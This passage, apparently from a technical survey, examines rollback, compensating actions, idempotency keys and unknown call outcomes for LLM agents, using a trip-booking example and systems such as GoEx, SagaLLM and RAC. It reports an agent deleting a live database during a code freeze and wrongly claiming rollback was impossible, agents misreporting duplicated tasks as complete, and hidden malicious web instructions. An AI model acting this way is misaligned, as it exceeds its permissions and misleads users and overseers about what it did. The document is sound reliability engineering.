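2. Book flight, cancel flight.
3. An empty sequence.

From this rule they prove that a saga either completes or has no observable effect, provided that the programmer pairs each action with its own compensation and parallel compensations don't interfere with one another. They call this an "illusion of atomicity".

The calculation omits the $45 because the model treats a booking and its cancellation as having no net effect. Butler and colleagues knew this was unrealistic. They describe a compensation as restoring an "acceptable approximation" of the earlier state, and advise engineers to make failures rare where the compensation is poor, so they don't disagree with Gray about what happens to the traveller's money. Their proof helps check that a program calls the right cancellations in a safe order, but it can't show that the hotel gives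 a full refund.

Gray's description fits external services better. The trip does not meet even the first constraint set by Korth and colleagues, which requires an exact return to the earlier state when nobody else has used the data, because the hotel keeps $45 even if no other guest ever looked at the room. Colombo and Pace point out that even a free reversal leaves traces, since an account with a payment and a refund differs from one with neither. Describing the trip to the traveller as "undone" is therefore an overstatement. "Flight and hotel cancelled, $45 not refunded" would be accurate, and the traveller could check it against a bank statement.

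## Finding and running compensating actions when an agent chooses its own steps

The author of a saga knows its steps in advance and can write a compensating action for each one, such as a cancellation for a booking. An agent picks each step after reading the result of the previous one, so nobody can list the steps beforehand. An agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences, and no programmer will write recovery code for all of them. The runtime has to work out which actions would reverse the committed ones, what inputs they need and in what order to run them.

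A compensating action usually belongs to a tool, not to a sequence, so the task is more manageable than the 100,000 sequences suggest. Ten tools need about ten pairings, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and a log of the calls can supply the order for running the compensating actions. It is harder to make sure that each pairing is right, that the compensating action's inputs are still available, and that someone has permission to run it.

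There is little research on this. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and counted 27 (6%) with a rollback mechanism. Some of these only revert an agent's own memory, while others compensate for a half-finished workflow or undo an effect on an outside service. The survey says 27 is almost certainly too high as a count of works that can reverse outside effects. It also found no work that reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's state has become corrupt, or what recovery costs. The 435 works came from targeted searches, so the 6% is only a rough guide to the whole field.

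### GoEx and undo after execution

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal in *GoEx*, arguing that people find it hard to check a model's code before it runs and easier to check the result. GoEx therefore executes the action first and then lets the user keep the result or undo it.

GoEx keeps a table of known reversals for calls to outside services. If the table has no entry for a call, GoEx prompts the language model to write a reversal and later records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues hope this will let the model be "wrong at most once". A developer who needs a guarantee can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the functions the table covers.

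A single wrong reversal can still do serious harm, and a reversal that worked before may fail with different inputs. Patil and colleagues give the example of a tool that takes as input the number of Slack messages to delete. If the number is wrong, the tool could delete messages that the agent never sent.

For databases, GoEx can hold a transaction open until the user decides, which gives a true rollback but may make other users wait. Alternatively, it can commit the change and rely on a second statement, written by the model, to reverse it. GoEx tests the reversing statement in a container, on a small database that the model also generates, and shows the user the outcome.

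This test can miss cases that the model's reversal doesn't handle. Suppose the agent sets every customer without a recent order to "inactive", and the model's reversal sets the same customers to "active". If all the customers in the test database start out active, the reversal passes. But if 40 of the 1,000 customers in the real database had been suspended for fraud, the reversal would reactivate them. Saving the old values before the update would prevent this. Patil and colleagues similarly suggest that the runtime keep a copy of each email before deleting it.

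When an action can't be undone, GoEx is designed to limit the possible damage. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's credentials, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank. Patil and colleagues presented GoEx as a design and did not measure how often the model's reversals work.

### SagaLLM's plan with cancellations attached

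In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), the system chooses the compensating actions before it books anything. In the paper's example, a language model drafts several itineraries for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget, and the user comments on them and picks one. SagaLLM then turns that itinerary into a saga of five bookings: the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. Each booking has a compensating action and a set of checks. If a booking fails, SagaLLM runs the necessary cancellations, replans the affected part of the trip and asks the user to approve the new plan.

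SagaLLM keeps a dependency graph to find the affected part. Each entry has the form (oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ), which means that operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. For example, the Cologne hotel depends on the train, on condition that the train arrives by the check-in date. If the train booking fails, the graph links it to the hotel but not to the flight out. SagaLLM also stores each operation's inputs and outputs, the model's reasoning, and whatever the cancellation will need, such as a booking reference.

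The model supplies the compensating actions while it builds the workflow, according to *POLAR* (2026), which presents another system for judging whether an agent's actions are reversible. This timing is useful because a planner that finds no way to cancel a hotel booking can still choose a different hotel. But the pairings of actions with compensating actions belong to a particular plan, and if something unexpected breaks that plan, the system has to plan again.

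Chang and Geng's compensating action for a flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees". This leaves the traveller worse off than before booking, although Chang and Geng write that a failed workflow returns coherently to its original state.

Their evaluation provides little evidence about cancellations. In March 2025 they gave four language models two scheduling problems, each with and without a disruption. In one problem, several friends have to reach a wedding by 3:00, and at 1:00 an accident triples travel times around the airport. In DeepSeek R1's revised plan, one friend, Pat, set out for the airport after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. This is good evidence that a runtime shouldn't rely on the model to keep track of what has happened, since a model that loses track of a completed drive could also lose track of a completed booking.

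In these problems, though, "compensation" meant revising a timetable, and nobody had to cancel a booking or recover money. If Pat's group is ten minutes into a 40-minute drive when the accident happens, the remaining 30 minutes become 90, and SagaLLM's formula gives a total of 100. Chang and Geng report worked examples but no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet they describe GPT-o1's plan as feasible.

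### Compensation among several agents

SagaLLM divides the trip among specialised agents for flights, hotels, trains, the budget and the overall itinerary. This makes recovery harder, because one agent may have acted on another's result. Suppose the hotel agent books a room in Cologne, the budget agent deducts the price, and a third agent buys museum tickets nearby. If the hotel booking is cancelled, the tickets may be useless and the budget is wrong, but the hotel agent has a record of only its own booking.

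If each agent keeps a separate log, the runtime can reverse each agent's steps in order but may not be able to determine which agent's steps to reverse first. A shared log solves this problem. *POLAR* describes how STRATUS, a system in which several agents repair faults in cloud services, has a single undo agent that keeps a stack of everything the others have done. STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each bounded group of repairs, and a severity score determines whether it commits or reverts the group.

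A stack gives a safe order for undoing actions but doesn't show which ones are related, so reverting everything since the hotel booking could also cancel a train that the traveller still needs. SagaLLM's dependency graph can prevent this, but if the model omits the link between the hotel and the museum, the museum tickets won't be cancelled. Missing links are probably more dangerous than unnecessary cancellations, which show up in the log, because a forgotten purchase may go unnoticed until the card statement arrives.

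### How RAC recovers from a log of tool calls

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that records what the agent does and uses the record for recovery, without a plan made in advance. It attaches to existing agent frameworks by intercepting tool calls, in the following sequence.

1. RAC writes each call and its inputs to a durable log, runs the tool and adds the result.
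2. If the tool fails with an error that looks temporary, RAC retries it, pausing between attempts.
3. If retrying doesn't help, RAC asks the language model for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, RAC works out from the log which steps depended on which, and compensates for all the completed steps, dependent ones first.
5. RAC adds a report of the failure and the compensations to the model's context, and the agent continues from there.

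For the trip with no available car, RAC would retry the booking, look for another way to rent a car, and then cancel the hotel and the flight. It would then report both cancellations to the model. Perera and colleagues believe this helps the model with the rest of the task, because it doesn't also have to manage the recovery. In their example, one agent changes a flight and a hotel booking, and another charges the customer a change fee. If the hotel change fails, RAC reverses the flight change, and the second agent can see from the report that no fee is due.

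RAC always rolls back to the start, whereas a saga with save-points could keep the flight and hotel while the agent tries another way to get the car. Perera and colleagues considered partial rollback too complicated to combine with an agent's changing strategy, and left it for future work.

In the published pseudocode, RAC also stops the rollback as soon as a compensating action fails, and reports the error to the user. If the hotel refused to cancel, the flight would stay booked because RAC would never try to cancel it, even though neither cancellation depends on the other. It would be safer to continue with the remaining cancellations and report all the failures together.

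### An annotation that names the compensating tool

RAC can identify which tool reverses another from the developer's settings, an annotation on the tool, or a query to the language model. The annotation is a proposed addition to MCP, whose existing labels don't cover reversal. For example, the description of a "book_flight" tool would contain an entry named "x-compensation-tool" with the value "cancel_flight", which must be another tool on the same server. The tool's developer writes the annotation once, and every agent that uses the tool can read it.

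The annotation gives the name of the compensating tool but not its inputs. Unless a developer has supplied a mapping, RAC has the model find the inputs in the log. For a flight, the model has to identify the confirmation number returned by "book_flight" as the booking number that "cancel_flight" requires. This is easy when the log contains one booking, but errors become more likely as the number of bookings grows.

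The annotation also doesn't include a deadline or a fee. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, proposes that each service return an "undo context" with every result. The undo context would include any time limit and the information needed to start the undo. A service that calls others would combine their limits, for example by passing on the earliest deadline. If the flight is refundable for 24 hours and the hotel accepts cancellations for 48, the undo context for the trip would give a limit of 24 hours, and an agent could see that it has a day to find a car.

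These proposals depend on service providers to write the undo routines and describe them accurately. An annotation that names the wrong tool could do more harm than a missing one, because the runtime would call that tool with the agent's permissions.

### What RAC's tests measured

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two ordinary agents built in the LangGraph framework. One of these agents had no special instructions, and the other had a prompt that asked it to recover from failures and gave examples. All four systems used gemini-2.5-flash and had the same tools, including those for cancelling. In most of the tests, RAC relied on the model to find the compensating actions and their inputs, so its scores reflect the model's mistakes.

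The customer-service tasks came from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The figures below are success rates.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |

"Success" here includes declining a task and leaving no side effects. In telecom, RAC fully completed 99% of the runs and SagaLLM only 2%, although their success rates were almost equal. RAC averaged 58 seconds and 176,000 tokens on telecom tasks, compared with SagaLLM's 32 seconds and 100,000 tokens. The extra time and tokens seem justified because RAC completed so many more runs.

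The team also ran five planning problems from REALM-Bench, the benchmark that Chang and Geng had used, three times each. The ordinary agent solved all five every time, so these problems can't show whether either recovery system improves success. However, on the wedding problem without a disruption, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took 646 seconds, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds. RAC's success rate on the Thanksgiving dinner problem is unclear, because one table in the paper reports three successes in three runs and another reports only one.

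The descriptions of these problems mention the failures that can occur, so Perera and colleagues added three problems with failures that the agent couldn't read about beforehand. In two of these, the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down. In the third, it books flights for three people one at a time, and the last booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. *UndoBench* (2026) similarly criticizes established agent benchmarks for testing agents almost entirely under undisturbed conditions.

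| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC | RAC with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Group booking | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The group booking is the most direct test of compensation, and it gives the weakest support for RAC. RAC cancelled everything in two of three runs, and SagaLLM did so in one. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for RAC's success rate extends from 9% to 99%. When the team switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC and the other systems failed all three runs. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucination. A reliable log evidently isn't enough if the model has to find the cancellations. The group-booking results don't include a version of RAC with handwritten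 pairings of actions and cancellations, which would have shown how many of the failures came from the model's choices.

The comparison with SagaLLM also needs caution because Perera and colleagues, who designed a competing system, tested their own reconstruction of it. They could not get the published SagaLLM code to work and its developers did not answer their message, so they repaired the code and rebuilt parts of it from the description in the SagaLLM paper. They have published their version, so others can check it. They also limited SagaLLM to three rounds of planning. When they lifted the limits for the problem with permanent breakdowns, it stopped without success after ten rounds and 5 million tokens, which suggests that the limits alone don't explain its poor results.

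### When RAC finds no compensating action

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would interfere with normal work. For example, a program that prints a line of text has no "unprint" command, and it shouldn't stop because of that.

This rule treats actions that can't be undone the same way as actions that don't need undoing. Suppose the trip agent sends its confirmation email before trying to book the car. RAC finds no tool for unsending email, so when the car booking fails, it cancels the hotel and flight and skips the email. If the report to the model lists only the two cancellations, the model may proceed as if everything had been undone and never send a correction. The rule is least suitable for the most serious actions because they are the most likely to lack a compensating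 tool.

Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest letting the user decide, or asking a language model whether an action has side effects. A simpler rule would treat a tool as harmless only if someone has marked it as read-only. RAC could then list every other unmatched action as "not reversed". Printing a line of text would add an unnecessary entry to the report, but the report would no longer omit the email.

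RAC also looks for a compensating action only when it needs one. A runtime that looked before each call could warn the agent that a step can't be undone while the agent can still choose another. *POLAR* does something similar by scoring how reversible an action is, using a structured description of how actions relate to one another, so the agent can see the action's drawbacks and side effects before it decides.

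### The Replit database deletion

A language model can also make the opposite mistake and declare a reversible change permanent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. By his account, the agent then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

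The claim about the rollback rests mainly on Lemkin's posts, and a single case can't show how often agents make this mistake. The mistake could still be harmful, because a user who believed the agent might have rebuilt the database by hand or entered new data that a later restore would overwrite. Whether a backup exists depends on the database service, so the runtime should check with the service rather than rely on the model.

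### Five reversibility classes

Another approach is to record in advance how far each tool's effects can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the exact earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
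| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without approval |

The class can depend on a call's inputs. A tool that the system doesn't recognise goes into R4, which is the reverse of RAC's rule and the safer default, though it means more interruptions. In the trip example, the hotel booking would be R2 because the traveller knows the $45 fee in advance, and the email would be R4.

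Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0. The other 203 mostly change something, and only 31 of them are in R1 and 18 in R2, while 115 are in R4. If these labels are roughly right, a runtime could restore or easily compensate for about a quarter of the tools that have effects. That would be discouraging for sagas, although the 20 servers are not a representative sample, and an agent may use the reversible tools far more often than the others.

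Waghmare and Sufi could compare their draft labels with the servers' own MCP annotations for 481 of the tools. They translated the annotations into the five classes by a fixed rule, and the result differed from their label for 118 tools, or 24.5%. For 33 tools, the annotations implied a lower class than the draft label, and ten tools that they consider irreversible were annotated as read-only. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of MCP annotations corresponds to R2, the compensable class, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison count as mismatches.

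The 118 mismatches can't all be counted as errors by the servers, because nobody has independently checked the draft labels. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help write them. Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Even so, the review agreed with the draft labels for only 75 tools and gave 67 a higher class. The study is convincing evidence that the existing annotations leave out information a recovery system needs, but its labels are too uncertain for an operator to adopt without checking, especially in a runtime that uses them to decide which effects to release before the commit.

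### Testing the undo before relying on it

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments are small, but they provide stronger evidence than the pair's labels. Waghmare and Sufi ran real tools for Git and the SQLite database on test data, applied the obvious undo and compared the result with the earlier state.

Removing the latest Git commit undid the agent's commit cleanly if nobody else had committed since. Otherwise, it removed the other contributor's commit and left the agent's in place. Similarly, dropping a table that a tool had created restored the original database exactly, but also destroyed a row that someone else had since added. The tool for changing database rows committed before it returned, so a later ROLLBACK had nothing to undo.

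Simple guards prevented the damage. For Git, the test program undid the agent's commit only if it was still the latest. For a changed row, it saved the old value beforehand and restored it only if the row still held the agent's value. If someone had changed the row again, the reversal matched nothing and the newer value stayed in place. Each scenario used only two sets of test data, and no changes arrived during the undo itself, so the guards could still fail on a busy system.

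The need for such guards is the main argument for having a developer write and test compensating actions once. A language model cleaning up a failed task could easily choose "remove the latest commit", which is correct most of the time. A tested handler can include the check for every later task. The risk of a wrong choice also grows with the number of steps. If a model finds the right action and inputs 95% of the time, and a correct request succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of reversing all of five independent steps is (0.95 × 0.98)⁵, or 69.9%. With handlers that always use the right action and inputs, it is 90.4%.

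Letting the model choose compensating actions can cover more cases than fixed handlers do. Developers won't write a handler for every tool, and some reversals need judgement, such as wording an apology or deciding whether to cancel a hotel or move the dates. A fixed handler can also go out of date when a provider changes its terms. GoEx's table suggests a reasonable compromise, in which the model proposes a reversal for an unfamiliar tool and a developer tests it before the runtime uses it unsupervised. For payments, access rights and live data, a person should review any untested proposal before it runs.

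Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change and runs those actions on rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the handlers for these actions still depend on the provider, even if they work in a test.

### The authority to cancel

A compensating action may need permissions that the original action didn't. Deleting a shared file may require only ordinary write access, while restoring it from a backup requires an administrator. If an agent removes a contractor's access to a system and the task then fails, the compensating action is to grant access, which few companies would let an agent do. Waghmare and Sufi therefore allow the label "restorable" only if whoever is acting can already write the old state back without help.

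Delegation can leave an agent without the permission it needs to undo an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an access-control design in which an agent has only the unexpired permissions that every member of its delegation chain holds. Suppose the traveller gives a planning agent the right to book and cancel, and the planning agent gives a hotel agent only the right to book. The hotel agent can then make a reservation that it can't cancel. If the planning agent's own rights last an hour and the car booking fails after 90 minutes, neither agent can cancel the room.

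The operator could avoid this by giving every agent broad, long-lasting rights to cancel, but an agent might then cancel the wrong booking by mistake or because of a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. It would be safer to give the right to a separate recovery program, and only for the booking references in the task's log. The permission should expire at the cancellation deadline, which for the flight is after 24 hours. If the program may have to spend money, such as the hotel's $45 fee, the operator can approve a maximum amount when the task begins.

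The runtime should confirm that this permission exists before booking the room. If nobody available can cancel the room, the booking is irreversible for this task, even if the hotel's terms allow cancellation, and the agent should leave it until last or ask the traveller first.

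## Calls whose outcome is unknown

A saga compensates for steps that succeeded and skips the one that failed, so the runtime has to determine which steps succeeded. Suppose the trip agent asks the airline to sell it the $420 ticket, and the connection times out after 30 seconds. The network may have lost the request, or the airline may have sold the ticket and the network lost the reply. The purchase has an unknown outcome, meaning that the caller can't determine whether it took effect. In two-phase commit, a participant waiting for a crashed coordinator also lacks an outcome, but it will eventually receive a decision. The trip agent may receive nothing more, because the airline may have already sent its only reply.

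### Retrying or giving up

The result depends on what happened at the airline and on what the agent does next.

| | The agent retries | The agent does not retry |
|---|---|---|
| The first purchase took effect | Two tickets, $840 charged | One ticket, $420 charged, but the agent has no booking reference |
| The first purchase did not take effect | One ticket, $420 charged | No ticket, nothing charged |

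When a call to book a flight times out, an agent that always retries will sometimes pay twice, but if it never retries, the traveller will sometimes be left without a flight. If the runtime treats the timeout as a failure and abandons the trip, it won't cancel the flight, even though the booking may have gone through.

The agent can reduce the risk by looking up its bookings before it retries. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with nine recent models on six simulated services, including billing, email and ticketing. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, and two weaker models did so in 18%. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, which made the agents more careful than they might otherwise have been.

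Automatic retries in the software beneath the model remove this protection. When Li added a layer that resent timed-out requests, as many client libraries do, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The layer didn't report the timeouts to the model, so the model had no reason to check whether the original requests had gone through.

### When the first request is only late

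A lookup can also mislead the agent. If the purchase is still waiting in a queue at the airline, the agent finds no booking, buys again, and ends up with two tickets when the first request goes through. In Li's tests, the same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of the runs with late requests.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. If the airline lost the request, the agent sees a timeout and no booking. It sees the same thing if the request is merely slow, until the request takes effect. An agent that always finishes the task must eventually retry in the first case, so it will also retry in the second if the delay is long enough.

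Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If the airline promised to complete or drop every request within two minutes, and its booking list ran three minutes behind, the agent could rely on a lookup made after five minutes. Few services document such a limit. In the tests where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a runtime that allowed for an hour's delay before checking completed every action exactly once in 84% of runs. Runs took 50 minutes on average.

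A late request can also defeat a compensating action:

1. At 12:00:00, the runtime sends the purchase.
2. At 12:00:30, the request times out, and the runtime abandons the trip.
3. At 12:00:31, the runtime sends a cancellation. The airline replies that no such booking exists.
4. At 12:01:30, the airline processes the delayed purchase and charges $420.

The saga's log now records that there was nothing to cancel, but the traveller owns a ticket. Retrying the cancellation a minute later would have worked, but the runtime didn't retry because it had received a clear answer. The airline could prevent this by recording the cancellation and refusing the purchase request when it arrives late. Otherwise, the runtime should keep the flight marked as unresolved and check for a booking again before the 24-hour period for a full refund ends.

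### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service performs the action only once, even if the request arrives several times.

1. The runtime creates a key, such as "trip17-outbound-flight", and saves it in its durable log with the exact contents of the request.
2. It sends the purchase and the key to the airline.
3. The airline looks up the key. If the key is new, the airline sells the ticket and stores the key with the result.
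4. If no reply arrives, the runtime sends the same request with the same key.
5. The airline finds the key and returns the original booking reference without charging again.

The runtime has to save the key before sending the request. Otherwise, if it crashed after sending but before saving, it couldn't retry with the same key. The airline has to store the key and the sale in one transaction. If it sold the ticket first and crashed before storing the key, the retry would look like a new purchase. The airline also has to treat the two requests as one if the first is still running when the second arrives.

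*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a draft protocol in which the service adds a charge to the customer's running total before it sends the reply. If the reply is lost and there is no stable record of the request, a retry can add the charge again. The proposed repair stores the key, the cost and the result in a single step.

Under a draft web standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the server chooses how long to keep a key, and the client must not assume that the key lasts longer. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the draft gives clients no way to establish that their retries will fall within that period. If the airline keeps keys for 24 hours and the runtime pauses over a weekend, a retry after 60 hours could buy a second ticket.

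Keys also solve the late-cancellation problem. The runtime can resend the purchase with its original key until the airline returns a booking reference, and then cancel that booking, instead of trying to cancel one that may not exist yet. If the delayed original arrives afterwards, the airline recognises the key and does nothing. This method gives a definite result, and buying a ticket just to cancel it costs nothing with a full refund. For the hotel, the same method would cost the $45 fee if the original request had been lost.

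In Li's tests, letting agents attach an idempotency key to every action that a retry could duplicate cut duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. Agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. But many services don't accept keys, and some make them optional for agents. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* describes a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its MCP version.

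### Where the key should come from

One way to produce a key is to compute it from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses this formula:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the last term is the time rounded to an interval. A hash function turns these into a short code, which changes if the input changes even slightly. A conventional program resends the same bytes, so its key stays the same, but a language model may write "aisle seat preferred" the first time and "prefers an aisle seat" the second. The airline would then receive two keys and sell two tickets. A retry can also fall into the next time interval, which changes the key even if the wording is identical.

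Standardising the arguments before computing the key helps. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 324 pairs of calls that meant the same thing, and 13.9% went unmatched. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. But the rules can't determine whether the agent means to repeat an action. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recordings of coding agents that had carried on after their code failed partway. In 30 cases the agent then did harm, for example by ordering a product twice. A key computed from the arguments would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of those cases. But it would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 cases, such as adding a product to the cart again after emptying it.

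Letting the model invent the key is also unreliable. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent send a bank transfer with a unique reference, then restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. In all ten trials the agent sent the money again under a new reference, and the bank accepted it. The agents in Li's tests rarely changed a key, probably because their first request was still in the conversation, whereas the restored agent's first request had been erased.

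An agent can also pick the wrong key from several. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other key. It reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also contained an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

The runtime itself should therefore create the key once, from the purpose of the action, and attach it. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking AI-generated workflows, records a hotel deposit as an obligation of a particular trip. If an agent proposes to pay the deposit again under a new key, the system rejects the payment or refers it for investigation. For the flight, the purpose could be "the outbound ticket that the traveller approved for trip 17". Rewording the request would then not change the key, and buying a second ticket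 would require another approval.

### Why durable-execution engines stop at external calls

A durable-execution engine lets a program continue after a crash by saving the result of each completed step, such as a model's reply or a tool's response. After a crash, the engine reruns the program from the beginning but returns the saved results instead of repeating those steps. If the trip agent crashes after booking the hotel, the engine supplies the saved hotel reference and the agent goes on to book the car.

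The engine has the same weakness as an outbox. If the engine crashes after the airline sells the ticket but before the reply is saved, it runs the step again. Saving the model's request beforehand helps because the engine can resend it unchanged, but the airline's service must recognise the repeat to avoid a second sale.

*Agent libOS* discusses how this limit appears in the theory of Durable Functions, Microsoft's engine. Its designers proved that a model of the engine with crashes behaves like an idealised one without failures. They also proved that replay from the log is equivalent to the model with crashes, for programs that always make the same choices from the same inputs. The first proof excludes external calls, because the engine may attempt the same work several times and outsiders can observe the duplicates. ExoFlow, another engine, covers external actions only if repeating them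 is harmless or the developer supplies an undo that is safe to repeat.

Vendors' descriptions can obscure the risk of repeating a call whose outcome is unknown. DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* promises "no duplicate refunds" in a customer-service example, but the refund in the published code only changes an order's status in a database, which is harmless to repeat. A real payment through an outside company would also need an idempotency key. Temporal's *Distributed Transaction Patterns* is more cautious and tells developers to define a compensating action for every step with an external effect.

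### CapLease and repeated use of one approval

A user's approval can also be used twice. Suppose a user approves one $500 transfer, and the runtime issues a single-use token for it. The transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost, so the agent asks again and receives a new token. The second transfer also succeeds, and $1,000 leaves the account even though each token was used only once. Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 tests with uncertain outcomes, and agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them. The rate was highest, 58%, when an acknowledgement was lost. These figures count repeated requests, which would have led to duplicate payments if a runtime had approved each one.

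Their system, CapLease, keeps a durable record of the approval itself, which passes through three states.

- Issued: the ledger holds one record for this action and this confirmation. Asking again returns the same record, not a new one.
- Prepared: one worker has claimed the record in a single atomic step, and CapLease has derived an idempotency key from it. Only then does the worker call the service.
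- Committed: the service has returned a receipt with the same key, and CapLease has checked it.

"Prepared" is a weaker state here than in two-phase commit, because the bank has promised nothing and only CapLease's own ledger has changed. If the reply is lost, the record stays prepared and the runtime retries with the same key.

Xu and colleagues express the guarantee as a chain of limits, where b is the number of times the user approved the action:

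effects ≤ admitted calls ≤ issued approvals ≤ b

CapLease enforces the second and third limits itself. The first holds only if the service also removes duplicates. Otherwise, according to the paper, CapLease "cannot guarantee exactly-once physical effects". In 12,000 test runs that killed and restarted the system, no duplicates occurred when the service honoured the key, but duplicates did occur in a comparison with a service that ignored it. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from keeping the records, not from CapLease's format.

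### An explicit "indeterminate" result

Most tools report either success or an error, and an agent may well take a timeout error to mean that nothing happened. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines three results instead.

| Result | When the runtime may report it |
|---|---|
| Commit | It has a valid receipt that matches the action |
| Deny | A check failed before the service could act |
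| Indeterminate | The service may have acted, but no valid receipt is available |

A missing receipt therefore never counts as a denial. After an indeterminate result, the caller has to investigate the original request and must not send an equivalent new one. This also applies if the agent switches interfaces, for example by clicking "buy" on a website and then trying the airline's API. Both attempts carry a key derived from the same task and request, so only one can commit. This guarantee assumes that a component beside the service uses up the key in the same atomic step as the purchase, and an airline would have to build that component. The three results are useful even without it, because the runtime can report them on its own.

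The wording of the report to the model matters too. In one of Li's tests, a protective layer returned a message that the outcome was unknown and that the layer would check before any identical retry. With this message, gpt-6-sol asked a person for help in 3% of late-request runs instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the layer's check couldn't detect a request still on its way. A message such as "The purchase may have gone through; do not buy again" would be safer than one saying that the layer will check.

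### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing the runtime's records with the service's to find out what happened. *Agent libOS* records each external call before making it, so that the record survives a crash. On restart, it treats the outcome of any call that may have gone out as unknown and doesn't repeat the call. It queries the service only if the developer has supplied a procedure for doing so. Otherwise, it can mark the task as needing attention.

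If the airline accepts idempotency keys and still has this one on record, the runtime can resolve the uncertainty by resending the request with the same key. Otherwise, it has to search the airline's records, preferably for a reference that it put in the original request, because a search by price and date could return a colleague's $420 ticket.

| What the airline's records show | What the runtime can do |
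|---|---|
| One booking with the right reference | Save the booking details and continue |
| Two such bookings | Cancel one within 24 hours for a full refund |
| A request still in progress | Wait and ask again |
| A request that failed and can no longer take effect | Buy the ticket again |
| Nothing | Search again later, or ask a person |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues accept a retry without a valid key only if the service can confirm that the original call ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result doesn't establish that. Li found fewer duplicates on services without a lookup (13%) than on services with one (28% to 31%), because agents that couldn't check usually asked a person.

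The person needs the time of the request, its key and contents, the replies received so far, and the deadline for free cancellation. They can phone the airline, which may have records that aren't available through its API. Meanwhile, the agent shouldn't book anything that depends on the flight.

The network can deliver one request twice, and the agent then receives an ordinary confirmation with no sign of the duplicate. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which Li found a duplicate. An operator should therefore compare the log with booking records and card statements for all tasks, including those the agent reported as completed. If the operator checks every few hours, a second $420 ticket can be returned for a full refund, but a monthly check would find it long after the 24-hour refund period had ended.

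## Changes in the world between preparation and commit

An agent can also go wrong when every request gets a clear reply, because the facts behind its decision may have changed since it read them. A stale read is information that an agent relied on but that changed before its action committed. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives an invented example from travel booking. A flight agent reads that the trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the request. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books a flight for the 14th.

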